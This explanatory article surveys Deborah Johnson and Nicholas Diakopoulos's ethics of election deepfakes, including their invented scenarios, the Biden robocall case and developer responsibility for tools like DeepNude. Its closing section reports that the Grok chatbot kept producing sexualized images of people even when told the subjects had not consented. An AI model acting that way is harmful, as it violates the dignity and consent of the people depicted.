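# Deborah G. Johnson on deepfakes and what to do about them

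## Johnson, Diakopoulos and their way of studying deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with machine learning to show a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The name comes from deep learning, the kind of machine learning used to make them. The first deepfakes appeared online in 2017. Between 2019 and 2021 Deborah G. Johnson, an American philosopher of computer and engineering ethics, and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who directs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, wrote several works on whom deepfakes harm and who should act against them. Their main case was the 2020 US presidential election.

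Synthetic media, the wider term, covers all images, audio, video and text that machine learning has generated or altered, whether or not they show a real person and whether or not anyone means harm. A cheapfake needs no machine learning. Paris and Donovan (2019), in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, list the usual means: Photoshop, lookalikes, real footage in a false context, and a change of playback speed. In 2019, somebody slowed down a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk, and it circulated widely.

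Paris and Donovan concluded that deepfakes are not a new threat to democracy, since people have manipulated footage for decades. Diakopoulos and Johnson were more worried by the Pelosi clip. They reasoned that if crude editing could find an audience, machine learning would let people make fakes faster and in greater numbers, and tailor them to individuals.

By 2019, software could already manipulate faces and voices in several ways. A face swap replaces one person's whole face with another's. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* describes this type as most common in sexual images made without consent. Face2Face, a facial puppeteering system and one of the examples in ViSmedia's *How can Deepfakes Impact the 2020 US Elections?*, transfers an actor's mouth shapes and expressions from video onto a synthesized version of the target's face in real time. The sound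 can be the target's real voice, an impersonator's or a synthesized one. Other software could imitate a voice without video, or change an interviewee's words on video when an editor retyped the transcript.

In a lecture in July 2020, Johnson explained how a video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump was made. The Chautauquan Daily reported that the comedian and director Jordan Peele spoke the words, and software made Obama's face follow Peele's movements.

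### Old moral problems, new species

Johnson came to the ethics of computing through a disagreement with Walter Maner, her colleague at Old Dominion University in Virginia in the 1970s. Maner, who was developing a course on the subject, held that computers create wholly new ethical problems. Johnson thought they only give old problems a new twist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*. She then moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, where she taught philosophy mostly to engineering students. In 1985 she published *Computer Ethics*, the first major textbook in the field. For more than a decade it set the agenda for research on matters such as software ownership, privacy and the duties of computing professionals.

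Johnson states her position most fully in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, an excerpt from the third edition of her textbook, published in 2001. She calls the ethical issues of computing new species of traditional moral issues. They involve familiar concerns, such as privacy, harm and responsibility for what one's actions bring about, but have some feature that makes the familiar rule hard to apply.

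Her best example is the ownership of software. Property law was centuries old when the first programs appeared, but any number of people can receive a program without its first holder losing it, and lawyers could not agree what kind of thing it was. If a program expresses an idea, copyright fits. If it is a process for changing the inside of a machine, patent law looks more suitable, and if it is a series of mental steps, perhaps nobody should own it. Johnson argues that there was no correct answer for the courts to find, and that they partly decided what software was by deciding how to treat it. She therefore also rejects what she calls the traditionalist view, that one can apply old rules to new machines more or less mechanically.

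She adds that technology changes what she calls the instrumentation of human action, meaning the physical events through which people do things. For example, a person alone in a room can press a few keys and launch a virus that damages the work of thousands of people, which would be impossible without a computer.

Deepfakes suit this account well. Diakopoulos and Johnson note that candidates have always misrepresented their opponents. In the past, though, accusers who wanted to be believed had to produce some evidence, and with a deepfake they can manufacture it. The lie itself now looks like evidence, but the wrong is still lying. This may be why Diakopoulos and Johnson never call for a new ethics of deepfakes and work throughout with ordinary notions such as deception, reputation and trust.

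Johnson joined the University of Virginia in 2001 and retired in 2016. From 2016 to 2020 she was an adjunct professor at the University of Bergen in Norway, with ViSmedia, a research project on visual technologies and the news media. Diakopoulos was also a ViSmedia researcher.

### The works and whom they address

On 13 June 2019, Johnson and Diakopoulos published *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* on Nieman Lab, the journalism site of Harvard's Nieman Foundation. The article contains seven scenarios, which are short invented stories about plausible uses of deepfakes in the coming campaign, with real politicians as characters. To gather reactions, they put the same stories into an online form, *Deepfake Election 2020 Scenarios Feedback*, where anyone could comment.

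In October, Diakopoulos and Johnson (2019) finished a longer paper, *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, and posted it on 1 November on SSRN, a repository for research papers. They raised the number of scenarios to eight and used them to work out the harms to voters, candidates and elections. In June, one scenario had centred on Seth Moulton, a congressman then running for president, but in the longer paper they call him "a particular candidate". The journal *New Media & Society* published the paper in 2021.

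In between, on 23 July 2020, Johnson lectured on deepfakes for the Chautauqua Institution, a summer program of public talks in New York State. The last of the joint works is a March 2021 column, *What To Do About Deepfakes*, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It has the same opening sentences as *What Should Technical Experts Do About Deepfakes?*, Johnson and Diakopoulos's joint talk for ViSmedia. The talk's title states the column's question more exactly than the column's own title does.

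The paper and the column differ in scope, so a reader who knows only one can easily misjudge Johnson and Diakopoulos's position. In the paper, they divide responsibility among several stakeholders and discuss four kinds of remedy: education and media literacy, subject defense (help for the people whom deepfakes depict), verification, and publicity moderation (limiting or labeling the spread of a fake). In the column, they address the technical experts who research and build synthetic media. They say that platforms, journalists and policymakers must also act, but don't set out what these groups should do. They leave publicity moderation off the column's list of remedies, presumably because it is chiefly the platforms' business. Instead, they argue that builders bear some responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their tools. They also go beyond elections to discuss pornography and financial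 fraud.

### Anticipatory ethics

Johnson and Diakopoulos use anticipatory ethics, which means examining the ethical effects of a technology early enough to change how it develops. The column cites Brey (2012), whose *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* places this work at the stage of research and first introduction, when the ethicist has to anticipate devices, uses and social consequences that do not yet exist. Brey considers uncertainty a major problem for the field and thinks only sound forecasting can overcome it.

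Johnson had set a more modest standard in *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability* (2011), where she considered who would answer for the failures of software that acts with little human control. She suggested that thinking ahead about liability could influence how engineers design such systems even if the thinking proved wrong. By that standard, a mistaken anticipation can still be useful if it reaches designers in time and pushes them in a good direction, though it might not.

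When Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote about deepfakes, people were already using the technology to make pornography of women who had not agreed to it. The two researchers set out to anticipate the first presidential campaign in which anyone could use it.

### How to build a scenario

Diakopoulos later explained the procedure with two colleagues at Northwestern. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, separate predictive scenarios, about what will happen, from explorative ones, about what could happen, and normative ones, about how to reach a chosen goal. The election stories are explorative. To write one, the authors choose a set of dimensions, give each dimension a value, and then turn the values into a story that respects both the real setting and the current abilities of the technology. The Nieman Lab article supplies these dimensions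 and values:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor | candidate or campaign staff; political action committee; foreign government |
| Motive | support a candidate; hurt a competitor; undermine the process |
| Medium | audio; video; image |
| Channel | social media; podcasts; chat apps |
| Phase of the campaign | early; late |
| Way of influencing voters | discredit by association; exaggerate a candidate's views; suggest corruption; show hypocrisy; stir up the base; intimidate voters; attack the election process |

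In outline, one of the seven stories has a rival campaign (actor) that wants to hurt a competitor (motive) before the early primaries (phase). It leaks fake audio (medium) that spreads through a blog and podcasts (channel) and makes the competitor look like a hypocrite (way of influencing voters). If the same leak came in the last two days before the general election, the competitor would not have time to answer. Johnson told The Chautauquan Daily (*University of Virginia professor Deborah G. Johnson to talk on deepfakes*) that late timing worried her most, because a correction might not spread before the vote.

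The table allows more than a thousand combinations, though many would make little sense. Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote up seven, and then eight, because one could reasonably believe each might happen. They assigned no probabilities and asked readers to think about what would make the scenarios less likely, so a scenario that never comes true does not by itself count against them. This makes the method hard to judge, because a scenario may not come true either because the warning worked or because the fear was groundless.

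In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar responds to critics who make a broader objection, that anticipatory ethics slips into technological determinism, the belief that one can deduce a technology's social effects from its internal properties. He proposes considering only plausible extensions of present technology within present institutions, and looking for particular hazards and opportunities without predicting how everything will turn out. The election scenarios mostly meet that standard. The technology is much the same in each, while the people, the timing and the channels change and largely determine how much damage follows.

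### Three kinds of uncertainty

Nanayakkara and colleagues compare scenario writing to building a statistical model. The dimensions are the model's parameters, the writers' beliefs about how each dimension behaves in the world are the estimates, and the stories are the output. The comparison is loose, as they admit, because no formal rule produces the estimates, but it helps show where a story can go wrong.

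Epistemic uncertainty concerns things the authors do not know but could find out. For example, research has found that false information spreads faster online than true information. Authors who assumed the reverse would write stories in which corrections catch up with deepfakes too easily. They can reduce this uncertainty by reading the research or by asking people with experience, such as former candidates who have faced online harassment. The 2019 feedback form was a small step in this direction.

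Ontological uncertainty is about whether the model contains the right parameters. If Diakopoulos and Johnson had left out social media, they could not have produced a story about a fake spreading there, however careful they were with the other dimensions. This uncertainty also covers what counts as a bad outcome, on which people may disagree. Perspectives from other fields can help, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete. The table above has no row for the deepfake's subject, so it does not prompt an author to ask whether a fake of a woman would work differently from a fake of a man. Yet Nanayakkara and colleagues themselves mention that women may be special targets of deepfake pornography.

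Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, so further research can't remove it. For example, two similar deepfakes may appear on the same day, and one may go viral while the other gets little attention.

Writers' own leanings matter too. Nanayakkara and colleagues suspect that computer scientists, who have an incentive to present their work as useful, will foresee too many good outcomes. Lazar sees the opposite tendency among academic critics, whose speculation passes peer review more easily when it is about harm. All seven of the original election stories describe harmful or at least dubious uses. That is reasonable for a warning, but it makes the stories a poor sample of what people do with synthetic media.

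### Uses that deceive nobody

Johnson told The Chautauquan Daily before her lecture that the main ethical problem with deepfake technology is deception, and that "if it's not used in a deceptive way, then it's not necessarily bad." Her examples of non-deceptive uses were parody and other entertainment, historical reenactment, and political speeches translated so that the speaker seems to speak the listener's language. In the lecture, she mentioned museums where dead artists discuss their work, and a clip that shows Burt Reynolds as James Bond, a role producers had considered him for in the 1970s. The column also lists education and training.

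Such uses seem to be common even in politics. According to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, most political deepfakes are not meant to mislead. Some are absurd satire, others promote a cause or teach viewers about deepfakes, and many are meant to improve a politician's reputation.

Deepfakes can also raise problems other than deception. ViSmedia's summary of the longer paper treats the subject's permission as a separate matter. It says a manipulated image raises no problem when the subject has agreed to it, and less of one when it is obviously false, as in parody. A parody can therefore fool nobody and still use the face of someone who objects. The museum's dead artist cannot give permission now, and permission given in life or by an estate may not be enough. Johnson's word "main" leaves room for problems of permission, but her short formula does not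 settle them.

It is also not obvious whose deception counts. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, divides a deepfake's life into phases, beginning with production, and judges the honesty of the people involved, so the same clip can have an honest maker and a dishonest distributor. It also separates dishonesty from wrongdoing, since a lie may sometimes be permissible. The scenario that Diakopoulos and Johnson added to the longer paper, which ViSmedia's *The Real Threat of Fake Faces* reprints, raises a similar difficulty. Users of a satirical website make parodies of candidates, the clips move to social media, and about one viewer in ten can no longer easily tell that they are jokes.

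## Eight invented election deepfakes and the harms they show

The eight scenarios range from jokes that some viewers take seriously to the blackmail of individual voters. The first is the parody website from ViSmedia's reprint, and the other seven are the stories from Nieman Lab.

- Visitors to a satirical news show's website use their webcams to move a candidate's face like a puppet's, and a convincing parody of a female candidate's health policy goes viral.
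- A veterans' group forms a political action committee (PAC), an organization that raises money to influence elections, and releases a film in praise of Seth Moulton. One clip, a battlefield rescue in Iraq, is synthetic, and the group doesn't say so.
- Three days before the general election, Donald Trump's staff post a fake video of Elizabeth Warren insulting white men in a private meeting. Warren and two news channels quickly call it a fake, but it enrages Trump's base, who turn out in record numbers.
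- A conservative PAC plants a video in closed evangelical Facebook groups. In it, several men claim to have had sex with Pete Buttigieg since his marriage.
- An alt-right group emails Black voters in three states a video of the Rev. Al Sharpton, who greets each of them by name and urges them to rely on the polling place given in the email. The polling place is wrong.
- A rival leaks fake audio of Bernie Sanders calling Iowans "hillbillies and rednecks." His campaign answers with a complete recording of the real event.
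- A foreign government texts voters fake images of themselves committing a sexual crime, and threatens to send the images to their friends and families if they vote.
- The Trump campaign fakes a recording in which a debate moderator seems to have given Joe Biden's team the questions. CNN airs it, and Trump refuses to take part in further debates.

Diakopoulos and Johnson sort the damage by who suffers it: the viewers of a deepfake, its subjects, or institutions such as the election itself.

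### Voters

Johnson gives a Kantian account of why deceiving voters is wrong. According to The Chautauquan Daily, she said in her 2020 lecture that people who give us false information undermine our autonomy and use us as a means to their own ends. A voter who goes to the polls because of the Warren video still makes a decision, but the video's makers have supplied a false reason for it. Any campaign lie can supply a false reason, but a deepfake also makes the lie look like evidence.

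This account doesn't fit everyone in the Warren story. Some of Trump's supporters don't care that the video is fake. Nobody has deceived them about it, so if it still motivates them to vote, it must do so through their anger rather than their beliefs.

In the blackmail story, an example of intimidation, the person who loses a vote is not the person the image would deceive. The voter knows the picture is false, but the threat works because friends and family may not. Diakopoulos and Johnson still class the story as deception because the image misrepresents what the voter did.

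### The people whose faces and voices appear

A damaged reputation can cost a candidate an election. The Sanders audio makes him look like a hypocrite, and a real recording helps him only if listeners can tell which of the two is real. The Buttigieg video damages him without showing him. The men on screen seem to testify about events that nobody else would have witnessed, so his campaign has no footage to rebut them. The campaign may not even hear of the video in time, because the Facebook groups are closed.

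Diakopoulos and Johnson also name a new harm of misattribution, persona plagiarism. They seem to describe the same harm in *What To Do About Deepfakes* without using the name. A deepfake's maker takes the subject's persona, meaning likeness and voice, without consent, and the misattribution exploits or denigrates the subject's reputation. The Sharpton email exploits his reputation by relying on voters' trust in him, while the Warren video denigrates hers. The Moulton film is harder to classify. It flatters him, but he hasn't agreed to it, and it causes him some embarrassment when soldiers from his platoon complain that it exaggerates.

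A real advertisement that ran across Iowa in 2023 is a harder case still. It used an AI-generated imitation of Trump's voice to criticize the state's governor, but the criticism seems to have come from Trump's own social media post, according to Tech Policy Press' *Confronting the Threat of Deepfakes in Politics*.

Taking someone's likeness may be wrong even when it does no harm. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, counts Diakopoulos and Johnson among the writers who explain the wrong of deepfakes by their harms, and considers such explanations incomplete. Kirkpatrick's main example, taken from the philosopher Öhman, is a sexual deepfake that its maker keeps private and nobody else can ever discover. Making it seems wrong although it never affects the life of the person depicted. Kirkpatrick concludes that people have a right to decide who may use their likeness as raw material,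 but admits there is a stalemate between readers who share the intuition and those who don't.

In elections, this disagreement matters most for parody. If everyone gets the joke on the satirical website, nobody attributes the words to the candidate, and it is hard to say what harm the candidate has suffered. On Kirkpatrick's view, the candidate may still have a complaint, because Kirkpatrick permits artistic depiction but objects to algorithmic simulation, and a webcam puppet has elements of both.

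### Trust in the election

Johnson said in her lecture that people who don't trust the electoral process won't trust its outcome, and that this hurts the winners as well as the losers. Diakopoulos and Johnson expect the blackmail in their story to keep few voters at home. But nobody could say how many, so the losing side would have grounds to suspect that enough people stayed home to change the result.

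Suspicion of deepfakes can do harm even when a video is real. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, recounts a case from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had not appeared in public for several months. In January 2019, a video of him set off a coup by soldiers who believed it was fake. Bongo later confirmed that it was real.

An early experiment also suggests that deepfakes may cause doubt more often than false belief. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed people in Britain versions of Jordan Peele's Obama video. They found that the video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. This gives some support to the worry about institutions, though trust in social media news is very different from trust in elections.

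### Why US courts leave most campaign lies alone

According to ViSmedia, US courts have been reluctant to interfere with campaign speech and have divided over whether laws against false campaign speech are constitutional. They may therefore hesitate to act against a deepfake that ruins a candidate's reputation, even though it looks like a clear case of defamation. Johnson thought judges are reluctant because they worry that it would be "too hard and too political" to draw the line between truth and lies, not because they consider such lies harmless.

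The Moulton film illustrates the problem. Moulton did serve in combat, and the soldiers complain only of exaggeration. A court would have to decide, in the middle of a campaign, how much heroism the evidence supports, and its ruling might affect the race more than the film did. Officials with the power to punish exaggeration could also use that power against their opponents.

The Sharpton email would be much easier for a court to judge, because nobody has to assess a candidate's record to establish that the polling place is wrong or that Sharpton never made the video.

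### A fake Sharpton and a fake Biden

Something close to the Sharpton story happened in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging it. He paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

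| Dimension | Sharpton video (invented, 2019) | Biden call (real, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | alt-right group | consultant who owns a get-out-the-vote firm |
| Motive | help Trump win by misdirecting Black voters | by his own account, to warn people about AI |
| Medium | video that greets each voter by name | one audio message for everybody |
| Channel | email that seems to come from the local Democratic Party | phone call that seems to come from the treasurer of a pro-Biden committee |
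| Phase of the campaign | two weeks before the general election | two days before a primary |
| Way of influencing voters | false polling places | the suggestion that a vote in the primary helps Trump and is better saved for November |
| Effect | some voters go to the wrong place and cannot vote there | three voters who later sued saw through the call and voted; Biden won as a write-in candidate |

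In both cases, somebody used the authority of a well-known Democrat to deprive Democrats of their votes, and disguised the sender. The real case was much cruder, with no video or personal greetings. Kramer needed only a cheap recording and companies willing to transmit it.

The comparison also shows that the 2019 list of dimensions omits phone calls as a channel and any motive like the one Kramer gave. He testified that the lack of rules on AI in campaigns worried him and that he intended the call as his "one good deed this year." The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, did not accept this explanation and concluded that he meant to defraud voters and deprive them of their vote.

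Prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of all 22 counts that reached it. His defense made two main arguments. The first was that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it only a straw poll. The second was that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in New Hampshire.

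He lost the civil cases. The FCC fined him $6 million for nearly 10,000 illegal calls with false caller identification, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, settled for $1 million. The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and three voters who had received the call also sued him. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to First Amendment Watch's *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*.

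The League's legal director called the decision a "critical precedent," which seems too strong. Kramer never answered the suit, so the court took the allegations as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge also assumes without deciding that private citizens may sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act.

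The successful claims concerned voter intimidation, artificial-voice calls that nobody had agreed to receive, a missing statement of who had paid for the calls, and a false origin. None required a judge to decide whether a statement about a candidate's record was true. The court also treated the three voters as victims of attempted intimidation, even though the call had neither fooled them nor stopped them from voting.

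Political callers still need a person's consent before calling their cellphone with an AI voice. In August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to waive this requirement before the midterms (Scripps News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

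### The record from 2020 to 2024

Malicious deepfakes played at most a minor part in the 2020 election. Meneses thinks the many warnings helped prevent them. Social media companies adopted rules against deceptive synthetic media, California and Texas passed laws, and the public became more alert to disinformation. If Meneses is right, the scenarios may have helped make the deepfakes they describe less likely.

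Meneses also gives a reason that has little to do with warnings. A good deepfake was still expensive and difficult to make, while selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. This alone might have kept deepfakes out of the campaign. Meneses relies on news reports and earlier research, which cannot separate the two explanations. About a year before the vote, the security firm Nisos had predicted that deepfakes would not be widely used in disinformation campaigns.

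By 2023, campaigns had begun to use deepfakes. In Slovakia, fake audio of politicians discussing election fraud came out days before a close vote. Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination circulated fake images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a public health official many Republicans disliked. DeSantis dropped out about half a year later. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) cites this case and an analysis that found similar attempts in ten other countries in 2023 had little effect on results. The Cairo Review describes the effect of deepfakes on the outcome of the 2024 US election as hard to quantify.

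The DeSantis images were only part of a campaign advertisement, much as the rescue in Iraq is only one clip in the Moulton film. Diakopoulos and Johnson thought this complicates whether and how the film's makers should disclose what is synthetic. It may help to ask what a viewer would take the synthetic part as evidence for. An artificial crowd or sunset is evidence for nothing in particular. A missing label matters much more for the rescue, because some viewers think a reporter filmed it and conclude that Moulton is a hero.

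### The interference that did not appear

Cavedon-Taylor names Diakopoulos and Johnson among the defenders of what he calls the pessimistic view, that deepfakes will damage democratic procedures, above all elections. He objects that if this view were true, deepfakes should have affected elections by now, and there is no evidence that they have. The technology is evidently good enough to do damage, since sexual deepfakes made without consent have already harmed many women.

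Cavedon-Taylor rejects a possible pessimistic reply, that political fakes, unlike sexual ones, have to be believable and so will cause trouble once the technology improves. Fake audio was already good enough in 2019 for criminals to imitate a chief executive on the phone and obtain $243,000 from a British energy company. A fake can also hurt a politician whom nobody believes guilty, by leaving viewers with a disgusting association.

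Cavedon-Taylor's own explanation is that politics is already so full of spin and lies that voters discount what they see, which leaves little reason to make deepfakes. He concludes that a more honest politics would make voters more trusting and so easier to fool. But deepfakes that create disgusting associations should work on cynical voters too. He acknowledges this but replies that crude edits and memes create those associations more easily.

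Diakopoulos and Johnson can reply that their scenarios describe what could happen and were not predictions. This partly answers the objection as Cavedon-Taylor states it. But Diakopoulos and Johnson claimed that the scenarios were plausible, not merely possible, and the scenarios include effects, such as record turnout after the Warren video. If motivated people have had cheap tools for years and no such effect has appeared, it becomes less reasonable to expect one.

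Diakopoulos and Johnson can also reply that deepfakes may wrong voters and candidates without changing a result. This seems right, and Cavedon-Taylor largely grants it. He cites them on these moral harms and directs his argument at their further claim about democratic procedures. In New Hampshire, for example, Biden won, but thousands of people had received a call meant to keep them from voting, and the League spent time and money correcting it. The reply gives less support to their claim about institutions. For that, they would need evidence that deepfakes have lowered trust in elections, and win-loss records cannot show whether this has happened.

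A scenario analysis can fail even if it predicts nothing. A story is poor if its actors lacked the means or the motive when it was written. It also loses credibility if similar fakes appear and viewers regularly behave differently from those in the story, for instance by recognizing the voice as fake and voting anyway. The three New Hampshire plaintiffs did that, but three people who chose to sue are hardly a representative sample.

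The eight scenarios could also leave out the most harmful use of deepfakes. They include sexual blackmail of voters and false sexual testimony about a male candidate. None includes a sexual deepfake of a female candidate, even though Johnson said in 2020 that the technology was most often used for pornography, mostly with the faces of famous women.

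## DeepNude and the responsibility of those who build the tools

On 27 June 2019, the news site Motherboard reported that the creator of DeepNude, an app that turned pictures of clothed women into nude images, had taken it offline. Diakopoulos and Johnson discuss the app in *What To Do About Deepfakes* because its creator contributed to the harm, along with the users who chose the women.

Diakopoulos and Johnson argue that DeepNude's developer bears some responsibility for the app's bad results, even if he was thoughtless and not malicious, because its purpose objectifies women and those results were not hard to foresee. He reportedly said he had not expected the app to go viral, but that excuse concerns only the number of users. If one man had used the app on one colleague, she would still have had a complaint, and the app would have worked exactly as its developer intended.

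### Many contributors

Behind this verdict is a general argument about responsibility, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Several people contribute to any deepfake, including the person who makes it, the developer of the tool, the company that runs the platform and the users who pass it on.
2. Each can point to the others, so it becomes unclear who should answer for the harm, and perhaps nobody does.
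3. Morally, however, each is responsible for what they do and for what they fail to do, especially if they could have averted the harm.
4. A developer who can easily foresee that a tool will do harm can avert some of it, by designing the tool differently or by not releasing it.
5. The developer of such a tool therefore shares responsibility with its users, and the easier the harm was to foresee, the weaker the developer's excuse.

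Diakopoulos and Johnson don't spell out the fourth step or say how large the developer's share of the blame is. Blame doesn't come in a fixed amount, though, so a man who uses DeepNude on a colleague is no less guilty because the developer is guilty too. They also distinguish moral responsibility from legal liability. They expect the law to have trouble with jurisdiction over the makers of deepfakes, and with free speech in the case of platforms.

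Johnson took a harder line in July 2020, when the moderator of her Chautauqua lecture asked what she would work on next. She had started working on accountability in AI, and The Chautauquan Daily quotes her as saying that "we're being set up to accept that nobody is responsible." She rejected that idea and held responsible the people who design and test AI systems and then release them, knowing that they don't really understand how the systems work. She was talking about decisions that AI systems make, not misuse by users, which may be why she named only the builders. But her remark also rules out the excuse that builders couldn't predict how a system would be misused, because being unable to predict what a system will do is a reason to hold it back.

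### Tools with many uses

DeepNude is easier to condemn than most tools. Many technical experts work on methods that both film studios and fraudsters can use, and Diakopoulos and Johnson admit that nobody can foresee every use. In such cases, they think responsibility is more about effort than blame, and that experts should try conscientiously to work out what people with good and bad intentions could do with a tool, then design it to limit the harmful uses.

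Of Diakopoulos and Johnson's two complaints against DeepNude, only foreseeable misuse could apply to a general image editor, which has no objectionable purpose. But almost any misuse is foreseeable in broad terms. Anyone could have predicted that somebody would use Photoshop to put a stranger's head on a naked body. One also has to ask how likely and how serious the misuse is, and how much a safeguard would burden everybody else. They give no test for weighing these considerations.

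Diakopoulos and Johnson point out that experts have had to decide before whether to work on something potentially very harmful. Physicists faced that decision with the atomic bomb, computer scientists with the Strategic Defense Initiative (Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles), and cryptographers in the early debates over encryption. Diakopoulos and Johnson expect some experts to refuse to work on synthetic media. Those who go ahead, they write, must recognize that they may enable harm and take steps to reduce it.

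These comparisons fit deepfakes only loosely. The bomb needed a large government project, so refusal by enough physicists might have stopped or delayed it. David Parnas, whom Diakopoulos and Johnson cite on the missile shield, objected largely that nobody could trust its software to work, whereas deepfakes do harm when the software works well. Encryption is the closest match, since dissidents and criminals use the same programs and anyone can copy the code. Yet in the 1990s many cryptographers fought a built-in limit, the Clipper chip, which would have given US agencies a way to read encrypted messages. They thought it would weaken everyone's privacy, whereas an image generator that refuses to undress strangers barely restricts its other users.

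### What became of the impact statements

Diakopoulos and Johnson praised NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for requiring every paper to include a "Broader Impact" section on the good and bad effects its research might have. The requirement began in 2020. In 2021, the year the column appeared, the organizers replaced it with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects. NeurIPS (2021) presented the checklist as a way to build on those sections, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility.

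Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, and about one paper in ten effectively opted out, sometimes with just the words "Not applicable." The conference allowed this for very theoretical work, and a quarter of the theory papers did so, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Statements averaged 166 words in computer vision, the field closest to most deepfakes, and 223 in language processing, even excluding one of 4,337 words. Authors also wrote somewhat more about positive effects than negative ones.

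Such counts are a poor measure of how hard an author thought. Ashurst and colleagues found some thorough statements, and they decline to judge the whole idea by its first year, when authors had little guidance and few examples. But they see a problem with incentives, since authors had reason to play down harms and little reason to engage deeply.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and tells authors they need not write a separate section on broader impacts. However, its code of ethics goes some way toward the further step that Diakopoulos and Johnson wanted, which was to limit harm as well as write about it. Under the code, researchers should disclose whether people could use their methods for harassment or to impersonate public figures, and models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards. The conference can reject papers that violate the code.

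### Inside an open-source project

A conference can only influence people who want to publish there. Many deepfake tools come from volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven members of one such project, which makes face-swapping software. They were developers, testers, moderators, hobbyists and professional users, all of them men. The researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Its leaders had published a statement against unethical uses, and they banned people who asked for help with pornography. They also helped recruit the interviewees, who were therefore probably more conscientious than most deepfake developers.

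Even so, many of the men felt they could do little about misuse. The project's license lets anyone run the software for any purpose, a principle known as Freedom 0. The leaders had discussed a filter against pornography and a watermark, but many participants thought these were pointless because other people could remove them. One leader feared that users would move to a copy of the project without its ethical rules. Some compared the software to paint or Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for what customers do. Others thought progress was unstoppable. When discussing the likelihood that somebody had used the software to try to influence an election, one leader said the culprits would otherwise have found another program.

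This last reply disputes that the developer could have prevented the harm. It is somewhat persuasive, because withdrawing one of several similar programs may change little. But Diakopoulos and Johnson hold people responsible for what they do as well as for what they fail to prevent. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a burglar a crowbar, for example, is responsible for the sale even if the shop next door also sells crowbars.

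The interviews also give reasons to doubt that restrictions are futile. One participant observed that people who want to make such pornography mostly don't care how the software works, so built-in limits would stop many of them, though not good programmers. Widder and colleagues add that a leader who lamented his lack of control had helped choose the license. Another leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. The reports helped him improve the software and he believed he couldn't stop such uses, so he tried not to read those details, which is hard to reconcile with a duty of conscientious effort.

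Companies the project depended on had more influence. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, had put it behind a login. One leader said the public statements were a response to this. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how GitHub quickly disabled some models after users complained, but not a well-known face-swapping project. Diakopoulos and Johnson's list of contributors omits the sites that host code, but should probably include them.

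Widder and colleagues distinguish between harms caused by faulty code or data and harms caused by how people use the software. Open code lets anyone find and fix the faults, but it also makes harmful use easier. Diakopoulos and Johnson's demand that builders design tools to limit harmful use works best if the builder keeps control of the tool. One interviewee made the same point about apps that process pictures on a company's own servers, where the company can filter them.

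### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI), is a general-purpose tool whose builder kept control of it. People can use it through Musk's social network X. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, in December 2025 all users got access to Grok's tools for making and editing images, and sexualized images, mostly of women, then flooded X. Researchers warned that some appeared to depict children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and the company limited the image tools to paying users. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that, in Virginia's view, this limit merely made the images profitable.

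In mid-January, xAI said it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal." Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualized images, even when users warned it that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

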